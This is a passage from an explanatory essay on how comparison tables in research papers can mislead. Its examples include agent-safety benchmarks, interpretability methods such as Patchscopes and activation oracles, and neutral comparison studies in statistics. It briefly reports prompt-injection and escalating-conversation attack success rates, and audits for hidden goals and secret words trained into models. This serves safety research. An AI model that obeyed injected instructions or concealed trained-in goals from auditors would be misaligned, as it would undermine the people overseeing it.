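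| Benchmark | Realistic environment (Bisconti and colleagues) | Real-world tools (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) | Multi-turn (Bisconti and colleagues) | User interaction (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Agent-SafetyBench | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |

For AgentHarm, at least, neither team made a mistake. An imitation email tool is a tool interface but not a real-world tool, and an agent can take ten steps without hearing from the user again. Still, someone who read only one of the papers would get a different idea of how realistic AgentHarm is than someone who read only the other.

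A scale with several levels shows how much a tick for realism can cover. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) sort 40 agent-safety benchmarks by how closely the test setting resembles real use:

| Level | What the agent works with | Benchmarks (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Recorded logs, with no live agent | 0 |
| Emulated | A language model that makes up the tools' replies | 1 |
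| Sandboxed | Real or structured tool interfaces in isolation | 34 |
| Containerised | Real tools inside a sealed-off computing environment | 4 |
| Live | Real websites and services | 1 |

If "realistic" means sandboxed or better, 39 of the 40 benchmarks get a tick. If it means containerised or better, five do.

The scale also gives a reason to doubt one of the blank cells. Li and colleagues class both AgentHarm and another benchmark, AgentMisalignment, as sandboxed, but under realism the *Boiling the Frog* table has a tick for AgentHarm and a blank for AgentMisalignment. Perhaps Bisconti and colleagues judged that the environment was not central to AgentMisalignment's design, but they don't explain individual cells.

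The *Boiling the Frog* table omits OpenAgentSafety, although it came out ten months earlier. Li and colleagues describe OpenAgentSafety's test environment as the most realistic of those they survey. Its 356 tasks use real tools, including a browser and a command line, so it should qualify as agentic, multi-turn and realistic. It takes its eight risk categories from earlier research, so it would probably have no tick for the AI Act. *Boiling the Frog* would therefore still have had the only full row if the table had included OpenAgentSafety, but readers would have learned of a close competitor.

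### When covering a gap is enough

Bisconti and colleagues could fairly reply that a new benchmark doesn't have to be better than the old ones. People usually pick one method for a job, so they need a reason to switch to a new one. But developers can run several benchmarks on the same model, and one who already uses AgentHarm may also want to know what happens when a user in an office escalates slowly. On this view, the AI Act column, where no other benchmark has a tick, is the important part of the table. It supports the weaker of the two conclusions readers draw from such tables, that the new work is needed.

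This is a good reply, but it means the authors have to show that the gap is real, that someone needs it filled and that the new benchmark fills it. The number of ticks the other benchmarks have no longer matters. The table can help show only that the gap is real, and only among the benchmarks it lists. As the previous section showed, authors can nearly always find some combination of properties that nobody has covered.

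The experiments are better evidence that the gap matters. In conversations based on the code of practice's loss-of-control category, 93.3% of attacks succeeded, about twice the overall rate, and every model's rate was at least 70%. A developer who tested only other kinds of request could therefore miss some of the worst failures.

### Descriptions instead of ticks

In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) also justify their benchmark by a gap in earlier ones, but they make the comparison in prose rather than in a table. DailySafe tests models that handle both text and images on 195 everyday conversations in which a harmless-looking request is dangerous because of something that happened earlier. For example, a user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to cut salad vegetables on it, without having said that it is clean.

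Their table describes DailySafe and four related benchmarks on six points, such as where the risk comes from and what the user wants. One of the points is the matched safe control, a version of a test with the danger removed. It helps to distinguish a model that notices danger from one that is wary of everything. The entries, slightly paraphrased, are:

| Benchmark | Matched safe control |
|---|---|
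| SaLAD | Safe rewrites of selected queries |
| MTMCS-Bench | Edits to the turns that carry the user's intent |
| SafeMT | – |
| IS-Bench | – |
| DailySafe | An edit to one earlier fact about the task |

Ticks would have shown only that three benchmarks have a control and two don't. The column uses words, so readers can also see how the controls differ. According to the caption, a dash means the published protocol has no control. Deng and colleagues then discuss MTMCS-Bench, the dialogue benchmark closest to DailySafe. MTMCS-Bench changes the user's intent while keeping the scene and the later requests the same. In DailySafe, the user means well throughout, and the control changes a fact, such as whether a van is too tall for a garage.

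Even this description leaves out the scale of the control. Deng and colleagues built matched pairs for 60 of the 195 conversations and ran them on four models. The models went along with the final request in 3% to 17% of trials when the danger was present and in 71% to 85% when it was removed. This result is much stronger evidence than a tick would be that the benchmark tests whether models attend to earlier events.

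Authors can still choose favourable points of comparison when they fill cells with words. If the same table were reduced to three tick columns ("Multi-turn dialogue", "Several images" and "Harmless goals throughout"), DailySafe would have the only row with all three ticks. But someone would first have to decide whether SaLAD gets a tick for harmless goals, because Deng and colleagues describe its user goals as everyday activities with both safe and unsafe queries. With the worded version, readers can decide that themselves.

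Li and colleagues' largest comparison has 45 entries, covering the 40 benchmarks above and five related works, such as datasets for testing safety judges. It lists each entry's year, venue, number of tasks, number of tools, main risk, type of environment, scoring method and main metric. The paper introduces no benchmark of its own, so it has no row for one, although Li and Fung also co-wrote one of the entries, ODCV-Bench.

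The table's weak point is the dash, which means "not applicable or not reported". A missing number of tools is a flaw only if the benchmark uses tools. Li and colleagues count 26 entries with a dash under tasks or tools and take this as a sign that the field lacks reporting standards, but some of those dashes may mean that the question didn't apply.

Li and colleagues use partial marks in a second table, which covers ten kinds of risk. A benchmark gets a full mark if it explicitly aims to test for the risk, and a half mark if only some of its test cases touch on it. The first author filled in all 450 cells. Three language models then reviewed them and suggested no changes to 99.1% of the cells. Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates how reliable the marks are, because the models saw the existing marks and did not code the cells independently.

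No benchmark has a full mark for robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rewords a request, but seven have half marks. With only ticks and crosses, the table would have shown either seven ticks for robustness or none, depending on whether a half mark counted as a tick.

A benchmark can get a full mark for a narrow test. Nine benchmarks have full marks for risks from several agents interacting, but all nine use sandboxed settings with a limited set of tools, and none tests whether one agent's error cascades through the others. The survey also has a small checklist table near the front comparing it with seven earlier surveys. Under "Empirical check", all seven have a "No" and the new survey has a "Yes".

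### Whether the benchmarks agree

Readers might expect a model to get similar results on benchmarks with the same ticks. Li and colleagues tested twelve models on four agent benchmarks. AgentHarm measures whether an agent complies with harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, and ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks ethical or legal rules to reach a target.

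The rankings did not agree. Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. They found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94). Three of the models show how far apart the results were (higher is less safe):

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
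| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo.

The benchmarks may still measure what they aim to measure well, since most of them test different risks. A model that refuses to help criminals may still fall for a hidden instruction. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same risk, and InjecAgent could hardly rank the models because ten of the twelve scored zero on it. The study is also small, with 50 test cases per model on each of AgentHarm and InjecAgent.

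The result supports the argument from gaps, since a benchmark for a new risk can reveal something existing ones miss. It also shows that a developer couldn't substitute one of the four benchmarks for another, even though all four would get a tick for being agentic.

### Different kinds of evidence behind one mark

A tick can also hide how the authors know that a method has a property. The problem is serious in interpretability, where a heading such as "Finds what causes refusals" can cover several kinds of experiment. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the evidence with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose "causal ladder" has three rungs. For a model that refuses some requests, they are:

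- **Associational:** certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses. A classifier that predicts refusals from activations provides this evidence.
- **Interventional:** changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, over some set of prompts.
- **Counterfactual:** for one particular prompt that the model answered, a specific change to the activations would have made it refuse.

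Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Activations might predict refusal only because both depend on something earlier in the network. Changing the activations experimentally can rule this out, but it doesn't show that they are the only route to a refusal. Similarly, if disabling a circuit changes the model's behaviour, the circuit matters on the tested prompts, but another circuit might do the same job. Three methods with evidence from different rungs could all get a tick under "Finds what causes refusals".

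Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports. They took 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, chosen to cover the main types of method but not at random. They gave each claim two scores from 1 to 3, one for the rung that the method can reach and one for the rung that the wording implies. "Correlates with" counts as 1, "mediates" as 2 and "encodes" as 3. The gap is the wording score minus the method score, or zero if that is negative.

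Claude Opus 4.5 did the main scoring with human oversight. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 41.1% of the claims and two rungs for 12.4%. Gaps were about as common in abstracts as elsewhere. Papers on finding circuits had the highest average rate, at 64%.

These figures depend on thresholds too. Some wording may be only a convention, such as "the circuit" for a circuit that researchers happened to find. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting the 12 claims whose gap came only from such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. Seven language models then scored all the claims again from the same instructions, and their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. One of the seven, Claude Opus 4.5, found a gap in 41.9% this time, with a single fixed prompt.

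Agreement among the seven models on the wording scores was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, just short of the 0.6 threshold Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The word "encodes" shows why scoring is hard. The scoring guide puts it on the highest rung, but a checklist for authors in the same appendix gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim.

The study measures how a reader could take the wording, and a hedge such as "may encode" didn't lower a claim's score. Joshi and colleagues say that nobody should cite the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. Authors often fill in rivals' rows in a checklist table by reading the rivals' papers. If a paper says that its method finds what a model "encodes", a busy author may wrongly tick a causal column when the evidence is only a correlation.

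Authors can use a symbol to show what kind of evidence supports a mark. One of Jacobson's first papers, about deforming shapes in real time, had a feature chart with some entries marked "Y*", which meant that the team had confirmed the property by experiment but had no proof. Someone disproved one of these entries almost immediately after publication. Jacobson calls this embarrassing because it showed that the team hadn't done enough experiments, and he accepts that the "Y*" misled readers. But he is glad that the chart included the property with an asterisk, because it left a clear record of what the team understood at the time. The discovery of the flaw and a proposed fix led to a follow-up paper.

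## The Patchscopes table and a later test of the same method

It is usually hard to tell whether a missing column would have changed what a checklist table seemed to show, because someone would have to run an experiment to find out. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for describing a language model's activations in words and compared it with earlier methods on three properties. Another team later tested the method for a fourth property, whether its descriptions contain anything that people couldn't learn from the model's input text.

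### How Patchscopes works

Language models write fluent English, so a model might be able to put its own activations into words. Patchscopes tests this with two runs. In the first, the model processes text that mentions the United States, and the researcher copies one layer's activation at the word "States". In the second, the model processes a different prompt, such as "The largest city in x", and the researcher replaces the activation at x in a chosen layer with the copied one. If the model then writes "New York City", the copied activation held enough information for the rest of the run to produce that answer.

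If h is the copied activation and h̄ is the one at x, the step in the middle is

h̄ ← f(h)

where f usually leaves h unchanged. The second run can also use a different model, and f is then a trained mapping that translates between the two. The researcher chooses f, the second model, its prompt, and the position and layer to overwrite. Several older methods turn out to be particular choices of these. For example, the logit lens, which turns a middle-layer activation directly into a guess at the next word, amounts to inserting the activation unchanged into the last layer.

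The copied activation is the only thing from the first text that can reach the second run. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the overwritten one can add information, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the activation contained all of it. They claim only that one can decode the information from the activation with the help of those layers.

### The table

The table has 13 rows. Nine are for earlier methods or groups of methods, and the four highlighted in green are for new configurations of Patchscopes. Its columns ask whether a method is expressive (able to give a rich description in words, and not just a category or a likely next word), needs no training data, and is robust across layers. These are eight of the rows, with the wording shortened:

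| Purpose | Method | Expressive | Training-data free | Robust across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | **Token identity Patchscope** | ✓✓ | ✓ | ✓✓ |
| | Logit lens | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| | Tuned lens | ✓ | Needs data for mappings | ✓ |
| Extract an attribute | **Feature extraction Patchscope** | ✓✓ | ✓ | ✓✓ |
| | Probing | ✗ | Needs data for the probe | ✓ |
| Follow how a name is processed | **Entity description Patchscope** | ✓✓ | ✓ | ✓✓ |
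| | **Cross-model Patchscope** | ✓✓✓ | Needs data for mappings | ✓✓ |
| | Causal tracing | ✗ | ✓ | ✓✓ |

The tuned lens is a logit lens with a trained mapping, a probe is a classifier trained on activations, and causal tracing finds which activations an answer depends on.

This table is more careful than most. It has graded ticks, uses words where a cross would hide the reason, and shows that the cross-model version needs training data. Even so, the other three highlighted rows dominate all nine earlier ones if two ticks count as more than one.

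"Expressive" is the only column in which every new configuration beats every earlier method. Without that column, the three dominant rows would tie with causal tracing and with attention knockout, which cuts connections between words to see what changes. Neither method is meant to describe anything. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say in an appendix that some of the earlier methods were not designed for the table's purposes but are the closest solutions in the literature.

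### The experiments behind the marks

Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran experiments for each of the three purposes. To test robustness, they used activations from each layer of four models to predict the model's next word. From layer 10 upwards, the token identity Patchscope beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens on all four models, by as much as 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers every method did badly, and Patchscopes was level with the logit lens and slightly behind the tuned lens. The table's two ticks against a cross are therefore a fair summary of the later layers but not of the early ones.

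For attributes, they compared Patchscopes with probes on 12 tasks, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six of them, significantly less accurate on one and about as good on the other five. The gaps were sometimes large:

| Task | Probe | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chief executive | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
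| Country a food comes from | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

The sport result was one of the five that counted as comparable. An appendix also lists seven tasks on which the probe scored zero. Including them in the main comparison would have made Patchscopes look even better, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues left them out because these tasks had too few examples to train a probe.

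The scoring favored Patchscopes. The researchers inserted each activation into every layer of the second run in turn and counted the answer as correct if it appeared in any of the resulting texts, while the probe had only one attempt. The probe also had little training data, since six of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, and it could only choose among answers it had seen in training. This last limit is a real drawback of probes and is the reason for having a column about training data.

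More important for the later test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only the facts that GPT-J got right when they prompted it in ordinary text, so a row for plain prompting would have scored 100%. This rule made sense because they wanted to know whether a single activation carries a fact, and there is no point in looking for facts the model doesn't know. But it meant the experiment couldn't show that Patchscopes reveals anything a person couldn't find out by asking the model.

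The ticks for expressiveness are based on descriptions of people, places and other named things. The second prompt gave a few examples ("Syria: Country in the Middle East") and ended with x. When the first text was "Diana, Princess of Wales", activations from the first two layers led Vicuna 13B to write "Country in the United Kingdom". With activations from layer 5, it described the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and with those from layer 6, it described Diana herself. This is evidence about how a model assembles a name from its words, which neither a probe nor a lens would have shown so directly.

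The researchers measured quality by comparing the descriptions of 400 entities with those on Wikipedia. The third tick, for the cross-model version, comes from inserting activations from Vicuna 7B into the larger Vicuna 13B, which generally brought the descriptions closer to Wikipedia's. This worked less well with the Pythia models, where the smaller one gave better descriptions than the larger. However, a larger model probably knows more of what is on Wikipedia, so its descriptions could score better on this measure without being any truer to the smaller model's activations.

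### A baseline that uses only the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined this difficulty. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who surveyed agent benchmarks.) They define privileged information as information that people can get by inspecting a model's internal state but not by prompting it. They call the model under study the target. A second model, which may be a copy of the target, produces the description.

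They used six of the attribute tasks, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in a text, and compared three approaches. Patchscopes had one activation to work from. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a method by Pan and colleagues, trains the describing model on questions and answers about activations, and provides it with the activations for every word at one layer. The baseline was the same language model with the original text and the question, and no activations at all. The average accuracies were:

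| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, neither method beat the text-only baseline. With Llama 3, LIT did significantly better than the baseline on two of the six tasks (an athlete's sport and position) and significantly worse on one.

The result doesn't prove that the describing models used only the text, because a model that reads a country's currency from an activation would score no higher than one that works it out from the country's name. Li and colleagues conclude that success on these tasks is poor evidence that a description reveals anything about the target model beyond its input.

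The Patchscopes figures should also be compared with care, because the two papers' setups differ. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested GPT-J, averaged over all the layers they copied from, and placed each subject in several passages from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues tested newer models, copied only from the first 15 layers and used the dataset's own prompts without extra passages. When they ran the Llama 3 evaluation one step at a time instead of in parallel on several processors, the Patchscopes average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, which they take as a sign that the method is inconsistent. The higher figure is still well below 0.64, although Patchscopes scored 0.86 on the sport task in that run, above the baseline's 0.76.

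### Rebuilding the input from activations

Li and colleagues tested whether a describing model, which never sees the original text, could still answer indirectly from the text alone. They trained models to reconstruct a passage from its activations at layer 15, using 8.8 million passages from a search dataset. They then applied these models to the attribute tasks, which were not part of the training.

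Reconstructions from the activations for every word scored 95 on an overlap scale where 100 is an exact copy. The best score from a single activation was 13. The sentence structure tended to survive while the details changed. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

Li and colleagues then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama 3. With text rebuilt from all the activations, the model averaged 0.64 across the six tasks, the same as LIT. With text rebuilt from one activation, its best average was 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes, which again had an attempt at every layer. With only one attempt, from layer 15, Patchscopes averaged about 0.10.

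So a describing model could score as well as LIT by recovering the input and answering from that, a shortcut that later papers call text inversion. The experiment doesn't show whether LIT does this. The case that the shortcut could explain the score is weaker for Patchscopes, because reconstruction from a single activation scored well below Patchscopes on three of the six tasks.

### Facts that only the target model knows

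To separate the two explanations, Li and colleagues needed facts that were in the target model but not in its input text or in the describing model. They invented 72 people, gave each a country and five favourites (a food, drink, sport, board game and type of music), and trained target models on about 36,000 biographies and interviews, a dataset they call PersonaQA. At test time the input was only "My name is" and a name, so a describing model had to either get the person's favourite food from the activations or guess it.

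In the strictest version, everything was made up. Thexyx Wyryx, for instance, lives in Lumina and likes a dish called Braiseroast. The trained target completed sentences about these people with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute. With Llama 3, both Patchscopes and LIT scored 0.00 on all six attributes.

A second version used ordinary names and real countries but shuffled the attributes, so that Mohammad Aziz came from France. The target model learned the shuffled facts. When LIT described the target's activations, it gave the shuffled country 3% of the time and the original, stereotypical one 94% of the time. The describing model had apparently recovered the name and guessed the country from it.

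Patchscopes seemed to do better here, at 24% for the favourite sport and 27% for the board game. Li and colleagues suspected this was because one correct attempt was enough to count as a success. Under the same rule, they let a model with no activations answer once for every layer that Patchscopes uses, and it scored 19% on both.

The zeros could also have occurred because the activations held nothing for a describing model to find. A model may know someone's favourite food without computing anything about food when it processes "My name is Thexyx Wyryx". Li and colleagues trained probes on the target's activations in a larger version of the invented world, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. The probes averaged 25% accuracy, compared with about 10% for random guessing. The activations in that version therefore held some of the information, but perhaps not much,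 so the experiment may be a harder test of describing models than it looks.

Li and colleagues also reversed the test by training the describing model, not the target, on the invented facts. A faithful description should then score zero, because the target does not contain those facts. Patchscopes scored between 0.24 and 0.50, and LIT between 0.12 and 0.45. Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses, because there were so few possible answers, especially for Patchscopes, which made many attempts. But those guesses would also come from the describing model rather than the target.

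### How expressiveness can mislead

In the Patchscopes table, a method earns more ticks under "Expressive" if it can express more. Ghandeharioun and colleagues' method is expressive because the describing model has fluency and general knowledge, but these also allow that model to supply an answer itself. Suppose the activation at "States" encodes only that the text is about the United States. When a researcher inserts it into "The largest city in x", the later layers can retrieve New York from the describing model's own weights. The output would be the same if the target model had already represented New York.

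Ghandeharioun and colleagues stated this limit when they explained the method. In the table, however, a stronger describing model counts only as an advantage, and the configuration with the largest describing model has the highest mark in the column.

The problem is milder when the target and the describing model are copies of each other. A correct answer still shows that the model knows the fact, as plain prompting would, but leaves uncertain whether the target had retrieved it by the layer in question. The problem is more serious when the models differ, for instance when an auditor uses the original model to look for a hidden goal that someone has trained into the target. Li and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama 3 described people from the shuffled dataset with about 2% to 3% accuracy, whether or not the target had learned the facts about them.

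The table also lacked a row for plain prompting, which means asking the model in ordinary text. Prompting is at least as expressive as Patchscopes and needs no training data. Robustness across layers wouldn't apply, because prompting doesn't use individual layers. Readers comparing the two rows would want to know what Patchscopes adds, so a natural fourth column would be whether a description contains information that the input text doesn't. Plain prompting would get a cross there by definition, and the accurate entry for Patchscopes in 2024 would have been "unknown".

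The omission is easier to understand given that Ghandeharioun and colleagues were comparing ways of examining activations, and their columns reflect real complaints about probes and lenses. They did include plain prompting when the goal was to get correct answers. On 46 two-step reasoning questions, a version of Patchscopes reached 50%, compared with 20% for ordinary prompting and 36% for prompting the model to think step by step. They warned that Patchscopes had an advantage here because they knew how the questions were built. They don't seem to have published a reply to Li and colleagues, who thank Ghandeharioun for helpful conversations.

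### Later work with the missing controls

The most direct response comes from a newer method in *Activation Oracles* (2025). Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained describing models on about a million varied examples and used Patchscopes as the untrained baseline. They cite the concern about text inversion and, because the original PersonaQA was not public, built their own version with 100 people and shuffled attributes. They trained each describing model only on activations from the original target model, then applied it to a copy that had learned the new facts.

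Training raised accuracy with the open models from about 5% to about 14%, and a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but they suggest that a description can convey something that is in neither the input nor the describing model. Karvonen and colleagues also tested their method on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. It found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses activations. On three of four such auditing tasks, it matched or beat the best baseline, including those that use only prompting.

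A different kind of control produced worse results. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave a target model maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. They then found 54 short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in its reasoning in both cases. Because the words were identical, a describing model couldn't distinguish the cases by recovering the phrase. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the describing model gave the same answer in both cases, and it never detected the missing fact.

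The same team did find some positive signs. When they pushed a model's activations slightly towards a "pirate" concept, the describing model detected a change before it was visible in the text. They also asked the describing model why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. This fell to about 5% when they excluded cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text.

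Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, changed the describing model's training objective. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction instead of correct answers about the world. This objective alone doesn't rule out text inversion, because a description that repeats the input might also help the second model rebuild the activation.

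In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) built the control into the training data. A language model splits a target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing an older set of training questions with these raised the score on AObench, the team's new test suite for such methods, from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes raised it to 0.435. A score of zero is chance. The suite is designed to resist text inversion, and it scores vagueness and invented details separately.

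Bauer and colleagues also point out that comparison with a text-only baseline can make a describing model look worse than it is. On a task about why a model was going to change its mind, the original activation oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation. With the last 50, it scored 2.10, higher than the target model scored with the full text. Patchscopes also had only one activation in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

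## How new methods fare in their own papers and in later comparisons

Patchscopes looked strong in the paper that introduced it and weaker when another team compared it with a text-only baseline. Several groups, mainly statisticians who work on biological data, have tried to find out how common this is. They studied measured results, such as accuracy, rather than checklist ticks, but the designer of either kind of table chooses what to compare and by what standard.

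### Neutral comparison studies

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) identified 55 articles, out of 5,100 in seven journals, that compared at least two classification methods on real data. Forty-three of these introduced a new method, and none concluded that it did worse than the existing ones. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

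Boulesteix and colleagues sorted the 43 papers by their claims about the new method into three groups of similar size, though they admit that the sorting was subjective. One group claimed better accuracy in general. Another claimed similar accuracy plus some other advantage, such as speed. The rest claimed only that the new method was about as good as the old ones. Authors who claim similar accuracy and another advantage have the most to gain from a checklist table, because their case depends on properties that an accuracy score doesn't show.

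Boulesteix and colleagues argue that the field needs more neutral comparison studies, which they define by three conditions:

- The main purpose of the paper is the comparison, not a new method.
- The authors are reasonably neutral. Someone who published one of the methods six months earlier probably isn't.
- The authors choose the methods, data sets and criteria rationally, for instance by including only methods that people have used in at least three real studies.

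A neutral study can still be wrong. The median paper in the survey used only five data sets, and a method's ranking can change a lot from one data set to the next. A biased study has this problem in addition to its bias. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) argues that, with few exceptions, a method's evaluation in the article that proposes it is only provisional.

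Boulesteix and colleagues also point out that when a paper introduces a new method, its comparison of the rival methods with each other is close to neutral. Researchers want their own method to come first and have little reason to care which rival comes second. However, they may not run the rivals very carefully.

### The same two methods in different papers

In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) examined methods for cleaning up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places in human DNA. For each pair of methods, they recorded whether the newer one ranked higher in the paper that introduced it. They then checked how the same pair ranked in later papers whose authors had developed neither method. Some of these later papers introduced a third method.

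| What they counted | Newer method won in the paper introducing it | Newer method won in later neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate tests within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

A tie counts as half a win. If newer methods were no better than older ones, they would win about 50% of fair comparisons. The 64.3% therefore suggests some real progress, and the drop from 94.7% suggests that the results in the introducing papers were too optimistic. With either way of counting, only about a third of the newer methods' lead over 50% remained in neutral comparisons.

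Buchka and colleagues followed the same pairs of methods from one paper to the next, so progress alone can't explain the drop. A method that is truly better than its predecessor should also beat it in later papers. But the study covers only one narrow family of methods and doesn't account for the size of each win. The literature search was not systematic, and the person who recorded the results knew which papers were neutral. Buchka and colleagues also couldn't calculate confidence intervals, because the same methods and papers recur throughout the data.

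*Interpreting protein variant effects with computational predictors and deep mutational scanning* (Livesey and Marsh, 2022) found a similar pattern among programs that predict whether a change in a protein is likely to cause disease. It reviewed the papers that introduced 25 such predictors, and in almost every one the new predictor ranked first. One exception, Eigen, lost to an older program on the main type of variant but came first when the test also included a second type. Another, Envision, came last in its own paper's test, probably because it was built mainly to predict the results of laboratory experiments, not disease.

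Later papers often reversed these rankings. The paper introducing the predictor Fathmm ranked it first of ten, ahead of MutPred, but two later papers introducing other predictors ranked MutPred above Fathmm. Another predictor, DEOGEN, beat five rivals on one data set but did worse than three of them on an independent one. Livesey and Marsh think this happens partly because many developers train a predictor on a database of known variants and test it on held-out parts of the same database. Quirks of that database can then raise the predictor's test score without helping it on other data.

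In a third field, the advantage of new methods seems to shrink over time. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, examined 28 papers on choosing which variables a model should use. On average, the new methods beat every baseline on 78% of the data sets. The average was 100% in papers from before 2010 and 68.5% in papers from the 2020s.

But coming first also became harder, because the average number of baselines rose from 2.6 to 7.7. If all the methods were equally good, the new methods in a typical early paper would come first on about 43% of the data sets, and those in a typical recent paper on about 15%. Relative to these figures, the recent papers report almost as large an advantage for their new methods as the early papers do.

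### Swapping the tests of rival papers

These surveys show that the advantage shrinks, but they don't show which part of a comparison produces it. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) investigated this with an experiment on two papers that each introduced a method for the same task. Each method was tested under the other paper's design, meaning its data sets, competing methods and evaluation criteria.

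The team did this for two tasks and stopped looking for papers once it had two for each. A paper qualified only if its authors had published R code that reproduced its results, and most papers didn't qualify. The team didn't contact any of the original authors. When it reran the code, all four methods did well in their own papers' designs, as the papers had reported.

The first task was to divide cancer patients into subtypes using several kinds of molecular data. The two methods were PINSPlus and NEMO, and their papers tested them quite differently:

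| | PINSPlus paper | NEMO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets | 34 | 10 |
| Competing methods | 3 | 9, of which Nießl and colleagues could run 7 |
| Criteria | Whether the subtypes differ in survival | Whether they differ in survival and in clinical traits such as tumour stage, each summarised in two ways |

The second task was to find genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. The papers on SFMEB and MBCdeg both relied mainly on simulated data, where the correct answers were known. Both measured performance by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a gene that differs between the groups than to one that doesn't. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

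Three of the four methods did worse under the rival design:

| Method | Own paper's design | Rival paper's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | First, by a wide margin | Fourth at best among eight methods |
| NEMO | First or joint first on two of four criteria | First |
| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Strong when fewer than half of the genes differ, with failures in some other settings | Last in 10 of 15 settings |

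Nießl and colleagues then changed the parts of the design one at a time, which gave eight combinations for the cancer task. The data sets mattered most. PINSPlus ranked first on survival on its own paper's data, whichever competitors and criteria the team used, but was among the worst on NEMO's data.

This is surprising because both papers took their data from the same public cancer archive, and all ten of NEMO's cancer types were among PINSPlus's 34. In its own paper, PINSPlus found subtypes with significantly different survival for nine of those ten. Nießl and colleagues conclude that PINSPlus fell from first place to near the bottom mainly because the two teams prepared the data differently, a step few readers would think of as part of the comparison. For one type of lung cancer, the PINSPlus version had 110 patients and the NEMO version had 341. The NEMO team also kept only the 5,000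 most variable measurements of one kind, while the PINSPlus team kept more than 360,000 in some data sets.

The data also mattered most in the gene task, and changing the competitors made little difference. SFMEB's AUC stayed at about 0.65 across the rival paper's 24 settings, but its rank varied because the other methods did very well in some settings and badly in others.

NEMO, the method that held up, was unusual in that its developers evaluated it by adding it to the results of a benchmark of existing methods, which they had already published and intended to be neutral. They had therefore fixed the data sets, rivals and criteria before NEMO was in the comparison. This fits the idea that designs chosen around a method favor it, but it is only one case, and NEMO's developers could still have adjusted the method to suit data they knew well. NEMO also fell considerably on two criteria when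 the team switched only the data sets.

Nießl and colleagues thought all four designs were sensible, and they don't accuse anyone of rigging a test. They also found that a default setting in the SFMEB team's software had sometimes inverted a competing method's AUC, so that a bad score looked good. Correcting this error increased SFMEB's lead in its own paper.

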